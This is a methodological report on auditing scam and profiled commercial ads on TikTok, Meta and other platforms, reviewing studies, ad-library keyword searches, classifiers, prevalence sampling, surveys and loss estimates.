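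On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked relevant videos until it had watched 25 or considered 51. Each pair then browsed the main feed at the same time for an hour a day over ten days, still engaging only with videos on its topic. Afterwards, a second AI model examined three frames from every video and sorted the videos into formal ads (which advertisers pay TikTok to show), commercial posts that the creator had labelled, unlabelled commercial posts, and everything else. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and each agreed with the model on the type of about 90% of them. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its feeds had filled with AI-made satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the researchers to classify.

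The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 (19%) were commercial. In the table below, "other commercial posts" include labelled and unlabelled ones. The last column shows how often the same topic appeared among these posts in the feeds of the minors with other interests.

| Interest | Formal ads shown to the adult | Formal ads shown to the minor | Other commercial posts shown to the minor | Share matching the minor's interest | Share for the other minors |
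|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6 | 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Fitness | 301 | 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Gaming | 208 | 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling minors for formal ads, but they had only 28 ads, too few to show either compliance or a breach. Three of the seven ads shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference is statistically significant in the researchers' own test, but under Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

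The result for other commercial posts is much stronger. The accounts used the website, where likes may not register, but the close match between posts and interests suggests that TikTok could infer those interests from the videos the accounts watched. The adults' commercial posts also followed their interests (64% to 92% matched), so TikTok may not be singling minors out. Ordinary recommendations are enough to bring minors commercial content that matches their interests, because an account that engages only with beauty videos will receive more of them, and some will be promotional.

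The DSA's ban on advertising to minors through profiling (Article 28(2)) doesn't cover this content, because the DSA defines advertising as promotion that a platform is paid to present (Article 3(r)). The ban applies if a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show a video, but not if the brand pays an influencer to post the same video or posts it on its own account. Of the 237 posts of this kind that the minors saw, only 14 carried the label that TikTok's rules require. The DSA requires TikTok to offer creators a labelling tool but not to add missing labels. Other EU law prohibits hidden advertising but doesn't specifically require platforms to stop delivering such posts through profiling. Solarova and colleagues recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose, extending the ban to match, and requiring platforms to find and correct missing labels.

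### Ofcom's audit of the advertiser's route

Test accounts can also show what a scammer would encounter when buying an ad. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Online Services with Advertisement Functionalities*, published on 10 July 2026, describes how the British communications regulator gathered evidence for its rules on fraudulent advertising. In October and November 2025, its researchers examined Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Google Search, Microsoft Bing and Reddit. They approached each service in up to four ways: as an ordinary adult user, as a business, through the ad manager (the software for running campaigns) and without logging in.

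The researchers recorded their screens as they signed up, prepared an ad, reported an ad and looked for help with a hijacked account. At each stage they answered questions from a codebook, such as whether the service asked for verification and whether it displayed its advertising rules. The codebook also classified design features as "dark" if they may mislead or pressure people, "bright" if they help people make informed choices, and "grey" if they are ambiguous. The team compared its coding decisions every week, and senior researchers checked at least a tenth of the work.

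Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Services with Advertising Functionality* reports its results without naming the platform each one applies to. On four of the seven services, an advertiser could reach the point of running ads after giving little more than contact or payment details, with no further check visible at that point. Three services required verification by a deadline. Preset options favoured broad audiences, and default budgets ranged from £25 to £65 a day. To report an ad, users needed three to six clicks and had between 6 and 33 categories to choose from. Only three services followed up by email. All seven left multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, off by default, which makes it easier for scammers to hijack an established account and advertise from it.

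Ofcom's researchers filled in the forms for an ad but never submitted one, for ethical and safeguarding reasons, since a convincing fake could have reached real people. Ofcom acknowledges that they may therefore not have triggered checks that begin after sustained advertising or higher spending. Stopping before submission particularly weakens Ofcom's finding that platforms did not vet links to outside websites before publication, because the researchers could establish only that no check appeared on screen before that point. A note in the same document places any additional checks on links outside the audit's scope. Meta says it reviews the landing page after an advertiser submits an ad, which the researchers could not confirm or refute without submitting one.

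Ofcom's audit could not measure the prevalence of scam ads either. That would have required counting both the scam ads and all the ads shown to a representative set of users. Its researchers used new accounts, avoided engaging with content and did not study what appeared in their feeds. One of the seven services showed them no ads.

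## How are scam ads found in a public ad library?

A public ad library lets an auditor count at least some of the scam ads on a platform, which Ofcom's researchers could not do. The auditor chooses which kinds of fraud to look for, finds words that such ads share, collects the ads that contain those words and inspects their landing pages. The auditor then groups ads with the same domain, payer or text, checks a sample by hand and counts the scam ads.

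Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) followed most of these steps for Facebook and Instagram in *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*. They did the study at the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications for KommAustria, the regulator that oversees the DSA in Austria. For September to November 2025, they reported 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads with a summed EU reach of about 1.008 billion.

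### Choosing schemes and keywords

The institute runs Watchlist Internet, a website that warns consumers about online fraud. The researchers started with schemes its readers had reported and found others by trying search terms in Meta's Ad Library. For each scheme, they entered a few likely phrases, read the results, noted who had placed the fraudulent ads, and looked through those advertisers' other ads for more phrases. They stopped when further searches turned up nothing new.

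The published list has 95 search terms for eight schemes. The 17 terms for investment fraud include "AI trading" and the names of well-known Austrians, and the four for gambling include "Chicken Road", a game. A useful term appears in many scam ads and few honest ones. "No experience needed", one of the terms for job fraud, could easily appear in a real job ad, so an auditor has to check its results carefully.

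A few search terms produced most of the ads. "No experience needed" accounts for 89% of the job ads and "Lidl discount" for 86% of the fake shops. Without the first phrase, the researchers' count of 18,140 job ads might have fallen to about 2,000. They found only 805 ads for loan fraud, and suggest that this may be because they started without reliable keywords for it.

Counts from different keyword searches are therefore hard to compare. The institute had found 36,000 ads for "ghost stores", online shops that pose as local family businesses, in the first four months of 2025. The new study found 9,955 in three months. Meta may have shown fewer of these ads, or the new search terms may have missed more of them.

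A keyword search also can't show what share of ads are scams, because it doesn't count ordinary ads. The cybersecurity company Gen instead collected English-language ads from Meta's library every day, without searching for particular scams.

### Screening the results

Auer and colleagues used a program to search the library for their keywords through its API, and removed duplicates by ad identification number. They then checked the page names, links and text by hand and removed ads that clearly came from legitimate companies, so doubtful ads presumably stayed in. The researchers acknowledge that they occasionally removed scam ads or kept legitimate ones, but they give no error rate.

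The researchers examined landing pages for only a sample of ten ads per scheme. They chose these ads for their wide reach, common wording and variety, and replaced an ad with a similar one if its landing page was no longer available. Such a sample can show how a scheme works, but not what share of the full collection they misclassified.

An auditor could check a random sample to estimate how many of the study's 83,216 investment ads are fraudulent. If the auditor followed 400 randomly chosen ads to their landing pages and found that 360 were fraudulent, the search's precision (the share of its results that are correct) would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 93%. The auditor could then report that the search had found between 72,000 and 77,000 fraudulent investment ads.

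Estimating how many scam ads the search missed requires a sample of scam ads from an independent source, such as screenshots from victims. If the keywords retrieve 60 of 100 such ads, the search has a recall of about 60%. Auer and colleagues describe their total as a conservative lower bound because keywords miss many ads. The total is a lower bound only if the missed ads outnumber the ads included by mistake, and they measured neither.

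### What the total of 634,041 includes

The table shows how the ads divide among the eight schemes and what share Meta had already removed when the researchers collected the data.

| Scheme | What the ads promote | Ads | Summed EU reach (millions) | Already removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | Fake casino apps and mini-games | 448,699 | 620.6 | 82% |
| Investment fraud | Investments that do not exist | 83,216 | 126.7 | 78.2% |
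| Fake shops | Imitations of well-known brands | 28,276 | 65.9 | 41.6% |
| Supplements | Pills with unapproved health claims | 27,171 | 53.8 | 52% |
| Job fraud | Invented jobs | 18,140 | 17.3 | 78% |
| Subscription traps | Cheap services with a hidden subscription | 17,779 | 102.4 | 4.5% |
| Ghost stores | Shops posing as local family businesses | 9,955 | 21.4 | 26.9% |
| Loan fraud | Loans that nobody intends to pay out | 805 | 0.2 | 11.8% |

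The total depends heavily on which ads count as scams. Without gambling, 185,342 ads remain. Auer and colleagues deliberately included offers that mislead people without clearly being criminal, such as subscription traps and ghost stores. An auditor who excluded gambling, supplements and these two schemes would count 130,437 ads, about a fifth of the published total.

The gambling figure is also an extrapolation. Meta limits how many requests a researcher can make, and "Chicken Road" returned so many ads that the researchers collected them for only one week, then multiplied by 13 to cover three months. This method assumes that the week was typical, and it counts an ad more than once if it ran in more than one week, though many of the ads ran for only a few days or hours. In the study's list of the ten largest gambling advertisers, every count is a multiple of 12 and none is a multiple of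 13, so the researchers may not have used the same factor throughout. The effect would be small, but the original counts, had they been published, would have shown which factor was used.

Auer and colleagues report that Meta had already removed 62.4% of all the ads, but weighting each scheme's removal rate by its number of ads in the table gives an average of about 75%. The 62.4% figure fits a collection of roughly 220,000 ads, about 35,000 of them for gambling, so it probably describes the ads the researchers retrieved.

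The study includes only ads that Meta had already shown to someone, so a high removal rate doesn't mean Meta protected people from them. The study also doesn't report how many people saw each ad before Meta removed it. Subscription traps, which had the lowest removal rate and ran for longer, reached about 5,800 accounts per ad, compared with about 1,400 for gambling. Meta may remove fewer subscription traps because they are not clearly illegal, but this can't explain why it had removed so few loan fraud ads.

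The study's summary describes the ads' total reach of 1.008 billion as "impressions", which is a different measure. According to a footnote, reach is the estimated number of accounts that saw an ad, and a sum over many ads can include the same account repeatedly. If one person sees an ad five times, that adds one to its reach and five to its impressions. The ads must therefore have had at least 1.008 billion impressions, and probably more, while the number of people who saw them was much smaller. In Austria alone, the summed reach was 123 million, about 13 times the country's population.

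### Grouping ads into campaigns

Hundreds of ads may come from a single operation, and grouping them can show a regulator where to act. Auer and colleagues found that about 70% of the ads for subscription traps came from three accounts. They also compared the code of selected landing pages and found clusters of websites that the same people probably ran.

The payer's name is a less reliable guide. A payer called "1" appears on 11,712 of the job ads, almost two thirds of the total. These could belong to one group or to many unconnected advertisers who typed the same character into the form.

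For *A Pill Hard To Swallow* (2025), Bouchaud, Romano and colleagues grouped ads by text before searching for keywords. They did the study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that had saved more than 450 million ads from Meta's library since August 2023. The researchers kept only texts that at least five different pages had published in identical or nearly identical form, since an honest advertiser seldom needs many pages to publish the same ad. This left 226,000 texts and 7 million ads.

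Some of these ads were legitimate, such as those from the shopping platform Temu, which had run the same texts on thousands of pages. The researchers translated the texts into English and mapped which words appeared together more often than chance would predict. The map showed clusters about investments and about illnesses, and the researchers searched the illness clusters for words such as "prostatitis" and "arthritis". They found more than 46,000 ads for unapproved drugs and deceptive cures, with a summed reach of over 292 million.

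This method can uncover a campaign that nobody has reported, but it misses ads whose text appears on fewer than five pages. Auditors should report reach as well as the number of ads, because the two can differ widely. Ads about a tomato trick that supposedly helps the prostate made up about a third of the ads but less than 1% of the reach. One group of weight-loss ads had a quarter as many ads but reached 25 times as many accounts.

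*Clickbait Cures* (2026), by Reset Tech, a non-profit based in Germany, tracked products instead. The researchers first searched for slogans that appeared in many languages, such as "Why are the pharmacies silent?". When advertisers began to vary their wording, the researchers searched for product names, which the library could find on packaging in pictures. They also went through each advertiser's other ads. When deciding whether to list a product, they considered whether it appeared in ads on both Facebook and Google, whether its advertisers also promoted listed products, and whether certain connected websites sold it.

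The final list had 390 products. Facebook ads for them came from 22,320 advertisers and numbered 350,549, with a summed EU reach of almost 878 million. Health authorities or consumer groups had warned about 76 of the products. Reset Tech included the others because their ads promised to treat or cure illnesses, a claim that EU law allows only for medicines. It does not claim that these other products are all dangerous.

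Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2024), an earlier note with the same title, had counted about 35,000 Facebook ads. The later total is ten times as large, but it includes ads collected for the earlier one and covers many more products, so the increase doesn't show that these ads became ten times as common. In *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026), a Meta spokeswoman told The Irish Times that the company was investigating and would remove ads that broke its rules. About two weeks later, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), a spokesman said Meta had removed them.

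### What the library leaves out

Auer and colleagues found several faults in Meta's library, most visibly in the payer field, where the DSA requires the name of whoever paid for the ad. Advertisers fill in the field themselves, and the researchers found entries such as "369", "wsdggggg" and "facebook". Bouchaud and colleagues found similar gibberish and noted that Meta makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy of what they enter. *Meta's Failure to Curb Digital Scams*, a report by the European fact-checking network EDMO, describes ads for fake diabetes cures whose named sponsor was apparently a restaurant in Rome. A plausible name therefore does not prove who paid, and an auditor who published it could accuse an innocent business.

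During the main collection, the researchers found almost 2,300 ads for a ghost store called "Elle Weber", but a later search for the name returned nothing. The DSA requires platforms to keep information about an ad for a year after it last ran, but *Mapping Compliance* (2025) notes an exception for ads that are illegal or break the platform's rules. The library should not include the content of these ads, and the platform should record their removal in a separate statement of reasons. If Meta had deleted the ads' text for this reason, a text search would not find them. This may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers had found many ads marked as removed in the same library. The study also spells the name "Ella" when it describes the failed search, so a typing error is possible.

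Other ads were in the library but did not appear in text searches. One promised a confession by "Benko", presumably the Austrian property investor René Benko. The researchers could find it by searching for the account that placed it, but not by searching for its text. They dropped several celebrities from their keyword list for this reason, although they knew scam ads used those names. In other cases the library showed only one version of an ad that had several, so they could not inspect the rest.

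Some pages that the library marked as disabled also later ran new ads under the same page number. An auditor who relied on the label would overestimate the effect of Meta's enforcement. EDMO's fact-checkers likewise found a page still running dozens of ads in June 2025 after Meta had removed dozens of others.

Auer and colleagues could not tell whether the search problems were technical faults or deliberate restrictions. They cite a December 2025 Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Meta had tried to make scam ads less visible to people who searched the library. Meta replied that fewer scam ads in the library also meant fewer on its platforms.

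Even so, Bouchaud and colleagues consider Meta's library more transparent than those of its competitors, mainly because people can search the text of its ads. Google's library can be searched only by advertiser or website, so an auditor must already know one of these. Reset Tech's researchers looked for websites with one of the 390 product names in their address, then examined all the other ads from the same advertisers. They collected 25,000 Google ads, of which 2,073 named a product on their list. A month after they collected the last sample, 122 ads had disappeared from the library. The difference between 2,073 ads on Google and 350,549 on Facebook may reflect the search tools as much as the number of scam ads on each platform.

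The best protection against disappearing ads is to save each one as soon as it turns up, along with its landing page, the search terms and the date. AI Forensics could study ads from 2023 because it had kept its own copies.

### What classifiers and language models add

Software can examine hundreds of thousands of landing pages, more than most auditors could open by hand. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a detector for deceptive advertorials, sales pages that look like news articles (*Paid to Look Like Truth*, 2026). They collected ads from 450 news websites, but an auditor could apply the same approach to landing pages from an ad library.

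The detector has two stages. The first checks the page for features that many advertorials share, such as imitation comment sections and any of 103 phrases from legal disclaimers. The second uses a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, to assess whether the website's domain is suspicious, based mainly on information from security and reputation services. The detector flags a page only if both stages give a positive result.

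To test the detector, the researchers labelled 731 landing pages by hand and classed 229 of them as advertorials. The detector found 137 of the advertorials and missed 92 (59.8% recall), with no false positives (100% precision). The researchers accepted the low recall because they wanted a reliable minimum. An auditor can estimate the true total by dividing the number of correct detections by the recall, provided that the recall is the same in the full collection.

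A detector with perfect precision in a test may be less precise on a real ad collection, where deceptive ads can be much rarer. Almost a third of the test pages were advertorials, whereas only 1.8% of the Facebook ads that Ali and colleagues labelled were deceptive. Even with no false alarms among 502 harmless pages, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Among 100,000 ads with 1,800 deceptive ones, a detector with that rate and the same recall would find 1,076 of the deceptive ads and wrongly flag 587 others, for a precision of about 65%. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of flagged ads from the actual collection rather than rely on a published score.

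Language models can apply a written definition without being trained on thousands of labelled ads. Roongta, Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini detailed descriptions of problematic web ads in *Sheep’s clothing, wolfish impact* (2025). On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with human experts was 0.79 on whether an ad was problematic and 0.74 on the category. Their definition includes ads that are merely annoying, such as videos that play automatically, so the scores do not measure how well the model would recognise fraud.

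A model that reads only the text will also miss what a video shows. *Beyond Metadata*, a study of YouTube videos, found that a fine-tuned language model that read only titles and descriptions had an F1 score of 77% (F1 combines precision and recall). The paper reports better results from models that also received images from the videos. Using images could help with Meta's library, where Reset Tech's keyword searches could not reliably find video ads.

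A newer kind of tool can look beyond the ad, which Ali and colleagues had thought machine learning could not do. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *ScamFerret*, gave a language model a website's address and nine tools for investigating the site. The model can read the page, follow its links, check when someone registered the domain, and search for complaints on search engines and social media. After each step it either gathers more information, up to a limit of ten actions, or gives a verdict with reasons. Using GPT-4, the system correctly classified 97.2% of English-language websites across four types of scam, and 99.3% of online shops in English, German and Japanese.

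Newer models may well do better. The written reasons also help an auditor, who can check whether a company really doesn't exist or whether a complaint is about the same website. But the page must still be online, so the system has to run soon after the auditor finds the ad.

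## How many scam ads do people see, and who sees the most?

To measure how common scam ads are, an auditor also needs to count the ordinary ads around them. Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026), at the security company Gen, counted both in *The Scam Ad Machine*. Over 23 days, they collected 14.57 million ads that Meta had shown in the EU and the UK, and identified 4.51 million of them, or about 31%, as scams. But the scam ads received only 304 million of the collection's 10.76 billion impressions, or about 2.8%.

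### The share of ads and the share of impressions

Both percentages are right, but they have different denominators:

share of ads = scam ads / all ads = 4.51 million / 14.57 million ≈ 31%

share of impressions = impressions of scam ads / impressions of all ads = 304 million / 10,760 million ≈ 2.8%

The results differ because a typical scam ad appeared far less often than other ads. Gen's totals also allow a separate calculation for the ten advertisers with the most scam ads.

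| Advertisers | Ads (millions) | Impressions (millions) | Impressions per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest scam advertisers | 2.53 | 58 | 23 |
| Other scam advertisers | 1.98 | 246 | 124 |
| Everyone else | 10.06 | 10,456 | 1,039 |

A moderator who opened ads from this collection at random would find a scam almost every third time, since 31% of the ads were scams. Scams made up 2.8% of impressions, so users saw about one scam in every 35 ads. Gen's article leads with "nearly one in three" and gives the impression totals without calculating the percentage, so a reader could easily assume that a third of the ads in a Facebook feed are scams.

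Counting impressions instead of ads also changes who seems responsible. Corrons and colleagues attribute most of the observed harm to the ten largest scam advertisers, who placed 56% of the scam ads but received only 19% of the scam impressions. If Meta had banned all ten, users would still have seen scam ads about four fifths as often.

Gen's figures don't show why the scam ads had so few impressions. Meta may have stopped many of them early, or the advertisers may have published thousands of versions on tiny budgets. Some scam ads have larger audiences. Those in the Austrian count reached about 1,600 accounts each.

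Gen collected only ads with English text, and more than half of the scam impressions came from the UK, although the EU has over six times as many people. The results are therefore weak evidence about scams in German or Polish. Gen labelled the ads automatically, based largely on the websites they led to, and gives no error rate. It also sells protection against the threats it was counting, which is a reason to have the labels checked independently. Gen calls its audience figures impressions, but the Austrian researchers obtained reach from the same library. If Gen also added up reach, its 2.8% leaves out repeated showings to the same person.

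### How many ads an auditor needs

An auditor who can't collect millions of ads can estimate prevalence from a sample. Suppose about 3% of impressions are scams and the auditor wants to be within half a percentage point of the true figure, with 95% confidence. The number of independent impressions needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005² ≈ 4,470

where p is the expected prevalence and e is the margin of error.

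Impressions from a panel of users aren't independent, however, because one person's ads tend to resemble each other. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-user correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one ad gives no clue about the same person's other ads, and 1 if each person sees either only scams or none at all. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for the resemblance. With m = 100 ads per user and a correlation of 0.05, it is

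1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

The auditor therefore needs about 26,600 ads (4,470 × 5.95), from some 266 users.

Recording each user for longer hardly helps. With 1,000 ads per user, the auditor would still need to recruit 228 people and collect about 228,000 ads. The panel would need at least about 224 members (4,470 × 0.05) however many ads each person contributed, so 50 volunteers could not reach this precision even if they took part for years.

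A platform could make the task much easier. Rob Leathern, who led product management for business integrity at Facebook until the end of 2020, argues that the public cannot judge platforms' progress because it lacks a denominator. In *The One Simple Trick to Measuring Abuse in Tech's $440 Billion Ads* (2024), he proposes that platforms give researchers a daily random sample of their ads in each country. A random sample of ads would show what share of ads are scams, which was 31% among Gen's ads. To measure exposure, the platform would have to sample impressions instead, or report how often it had shown each ad. If it drew impressions at random from all its users, few would come from the same person, so about 4,470 would be enough.

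### Correcting for labelling errors

A large sample doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of scam ads that it flags (the same thing as recall), and its specificity is the share of harmless ads that it leaves alone. The ads it flags are a mixture of scams it caught and harmless ads it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

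Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of ads as scams, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of scams is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. This is below 12% because the classifier misses a fifth of the scams but wrongly flags a larger number of legitimate ads.

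If the same classifier flagged only 3% of ads, the formula would give −0.02 / 0.75, or about −2.7%, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.95, the classifier should flag about 5% of ads even if none are scams. A sample of a few dozen ads could fall below 5% by chance. In a large sample, a negative result means that the true specificity for these ads is at least 0.97, not the assumed 0.95. The auditor should check a random sample of the flagged and unflagged ads by hand and re-estimate the error rates, rather than report zero scams.

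The correction can move Gen's two percentages in opposite directions. If Gen's labels had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true share of ads would be about 37%, higher than the published figure. The share of impressions would fall from 2.8% to about 1.1%, assuming errors were equally common among widely shown ads. These error rates are invented, but they show that false alarms affect the lower percentage much more. Before publishing the share of impressions, an auditor should make sure that the most widely shown ads are labeled correctly.

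### Who sees the most scam ads

Even an accurate average doesn't show whether a few people see scams constantly. The most detailed evidence about individual users comes from the Facebook panel that Ali and colleagues ran from November 2021 to September 2022. Their data predate most of today's AI tools for making and targeting ads, so the percentages may no longer hold.

The researchers recruited people through Facebook ads and Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Participants had to use Facebook on a computer for at least ten minutes a day, and could earn up to $60. Of the 184 who enrolled, the researchers kept the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. They labelled a random sample of up to 200 ads per person per month. They labelled the first two months of ads themselves, then trained two students to label ads and compared the students' labels with their own each month on a shared 5%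 of the ads. The final agreement was 0.726 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their "deceptive" category included misleading claims and predatory business practices as well as outright fraud.

Of the panel's participants, 36 (27%) received 80% of all impressions of deceptive ads. On average, they each saw about 11 times as many as the other 96 participants. Some of this gap reflects how much people use Facebook, since 60 participants received 80% of the impressions of neutral ads. Chance also contributes, because the researchers found only about four deceptive ads per participant. But deceptive ads were the most unevenly distributed of any category, and differences in Facebook use can't explain why some people also had a much larger share of problematic ads in their feeds. About 10% of the median participant's ads were problematic in the study's wider sense, but for some participants the share was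 more than three times as high.

An earlier stage of the project, with 41 participants and 3,200 ads, suggested the same pattern. In *All Things Unequal*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues describe one person for whom a quarter of ads were clickbait, compared with one in 35 on average. Individual figures from this stage are uncertain because some participants contributed as few as 25 ads.

Older people saw somewhat more deceptive ads in the later study. Deceptive ads made up about 0.8% of the ads seen by the baseline group (white men born in 1980 or later without a college degree). Being born before 1980 added 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 2. That would more than double the share, but the evidence is not strong. The researchers estimated 36 such effects, and about two would be statistically significant by chance alone.

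Advertisers were partly responsible, because they were more likely to include older people in the targeting of deceptive ads than of neutral ones. But even among ads open to every American adult, the share of problematic ads was 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants than for younger ones. Clickbait made up more than half of that difference. For deceptive ads alone, the estimate was again 1.1 points but no longer statistically significant. Among the ads open to all adults, the share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but the panel had only 16 Hispanic participants.

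If the within-user correlation in this panel was also 0.05, the clustering formula implies that its roughly 30,000 labelled ads carry only about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. The margin of error on the overall share of deceptive ads, 1.8%, is then about half a percentage point instead of 0.15 points.

### What people say they have seen

Surveys can reach many more people than a panel that records ads. For Ofcom's *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 4,285 British adults online in December 2024. Of these, 51% said they had at some point seen a paid ad on a search engine, social network or video site that they suspected was a scam.

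About 18% of adults see scam ads frequently, meaning more than half the times they go online. Ofcom's summary gives the figure as 36%, but the questionnaire in its *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research Technical Report* (2026) shows that Ofcom asked this question only of people who had already said they had seen one.

Respondents also misjudge ads, and the survey partly measured how often. It showed everyone five ads and asked whether each was genuine. The share who correctly identified a scam ranged from 37%, for a search ad impersonating the phone company Lycamobile, to 85%, for a fake Tesco voucher. The only genuine ad, from the internet provider TalkTalk, was called a scam by 15%. Being tested may have made respondents more suspicious than usual. But scam ads are so rare that if people wrongly suspect even a few per cent of honest ads, most of the "scams" they remember could be honest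 ads. Asking people about ads they found suspicious is therefore a poor way to estimate how common scam ads are.

Survey questions about losses are more useful, because people are more likely to know whether they lost money. In Ofcom's survey, 30% of adults had at some time clicked on or otherwise engaged with a fraudulent ad. Of these, 26% lost money the last time it happened, or about 8% of all adults. Roughly two thirds of those who lost money lost less than £100.

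Public First's *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money*, based on 2,008 people in May and June 2026, reports a share three times as high as Ofcom's. Part of the gap may be because Ofcom asked only about the latest incident and so missed people who had lost money earlier. Which?'s *The ripples of fraud* found in August 2025 that 14% of more than 8,000 adults had experienced a scam in the past year, but this includes scams by any route, such as phone and email. An auditor comparing surveys should first check that they cover the same period and kinds of scam.

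### Juniper's estimate for Europe

The largest published figure is a model-based estimate that Europeans saw 993 billion scam ads on social media in 2025. It comes from Juniper Research's *Protecting Users* (2026), a white paper for the financial technology company Revolut, and uses public data on six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. That would be 10% of all social media ad impressions, close to the share of its revenue that Meta internally estimated came from scams and other banned ads. Juniper defines a scam ad as a deceptive paid post that tricks people into giving up money, personal information or access to an account.

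The 993 billion figure counts only scam ad impressions, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Social Media Platforms Earn Billions from Scam Ads* reported it as the total for all ads, with scams making up a tenth. That would make the number of scam impressions ten times too low.

Juniper's estimate would amount to about 63 billion scam impressions over 23 days, roughly 200 times as many as Gen found. Most of this difference comes from coverage. Gen's whole collection, including ordinary ads, had less than 2% of the ad impressions that Juniper's figures imply for the same length of time. The scam shares of ad impressions are much closer, at 10% for Juniper and 2.8% for Gen.

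The estimated number of scam ads a person sees depends heavily on which of these shares is used. According to UKTN's *Social media platforms gained £430m in 2025 from UK scam ads* (2026), Juniper estimates that the average British user sees 185 scam ads a month. If these are 10% of the total, the user sees 1,850 ads a month. About 52 of those would be scams at Gen's share, and about 33 at the 1.8% from Ali's panel. All three figures are averages. If scams were as concentrated as in Ali's panel, then at Gen's share a quarter of users would see about 150 a month and everyone else about 14.

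Juniper's financial figures are harder to believe. It estimates that platforms earned £430 million from scam ads aimed at British users, who lost only £44 million to them. On these numbers, scammers spent almost ten pounds on advertising for every pound they took, and few would stay in business at that rate. Juniper may have overestimated the number of scam ads or what they cost, or its figure for losses may leave out most of what victims pay. The European revenue figure of £3.8 billion isn't independent evidence of the scale, because it is 10% of total ad revenue, the same as scam ads' share of impressions. It seems to be based on the assumption that a scam ad earns as much per showing as any other.

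Revolut also has an interest in the result, because banks and payment companies often have to reimburse fraud victims and want social media companies to bear more of the cost. This doesn't make Juniper's estimate wrong, but an auditor shouldn't use it as a baseline without testing the 10% figure.

Regulators have so far published less precise figures. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) referred to millions of scam ads with billions of impressions in the EU. It gave no time period and no total for all ads, so readers cannot calculate the prevalence of scam ads from these figures.

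### Why exposure doesn't convert directly into loss

It is tempting to multiply the number of scam impressions by an average loss. But the money that people lose to a scheme depends on several steps:

loss = impressions × chance of clicking × chance of paying after a click × average payment

A scam ad with fewer impressions can cause greater losses, depending on how many people click, how many of them pay, and how much each loses. In an invented example, a fake shoe shop gets a million impressions, and 1% of them lead to a click. If 2% of the people who click place a £50 order, victims lose £10,000 in total. A fake investment platform gets 100,000 impressions, and 0.5% of them lead to a click. Only 1% of the people who click invest, but they lose £10,000 each. Their total loss is £50,000, five times that of the shoe shop's victims.

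Reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show a similar contrast. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), people reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media. More than 40% of those who lost money said they had ordered something from an ad, and typically the goods never arrived. But over half of the money, $1.1 billion, went to investment scammers. So a platform could protect many people by removing every fake shop without preventing most of the reported losses.

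Only part of the $2.1 billion was lost to scams that began with an ad, and the FTC doesn't give a separate total for ads. Some investment scams began with an ad, but others began with an ordinary post or a message from a friendly "advisor". Romance scams cost a further $298 million.

Impression counts don't include the private conversations that scammers have with people who engage with their ads, which can continue long after the platform has removed the ad. In Ofcom's survey, 41% of the people whom a scammer contacted after they had engaged with an ad lost money, compared with 26% of everyone who had engaged with one. This doesn't prove that the contact caused the loss, since scammers may pursue the people who seem most willing to pay.

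The people who see the most scam ads may not be the ones who lose money most often. Older participants saw more deceptive ads in Ali's panel, but in Ofcom's survey adults under 25 were the most likely to have engaged with a fraudulent ad (39%) and were more likely than average to lose money when they did (36%). In FTC data, social media accounted for 40% of loss reports from people aged 18 to 29 and 14% from those aged 80 or over. These shares compare social media with other routes such as phone calls, so they don't mean that young people face a greater overall risk of fraud.

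Reported losses are incomplete as well. The FTC cites 2021 research which found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If people reported small and large losses equally often, the $2.1 billion in reported losses would imply a true total of about $44 billion. The true total is probably well below that, because someone who loses their savings is probably more likely to complain than someone who loses $30 on a pair of shoes. Some of the roughly eightfold increase in reported losses between 2020 and 2025 could also come from changes in the share of victims who report.

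## What can an inside auditor see, and how independent is the audit?

Scams made up 2.8% of ad impressions in Gen's data and 10% in Juniper's model, and nobody outside the platforms can tell which figure is closer to the truth. An inside auditor could settle the question for one platform by drawing several thousand impressions at random from its delivery records and checking each ad. But inside auditors work for the company, so it can influence what they examine and how much the public learns.

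### The records that matter

Gurley and Allen (2026), in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, describe how platforms detect scam ads from the inside. They wrote the report for Ofcom on behalf of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit whose members have worked on safety at online platforms, and interviewed some of those members for it. They name eight experts, including Rob Leathern, who proposed that platforms publish random samples of their ads. The table lists the records that would help most in an audit of scam ads.

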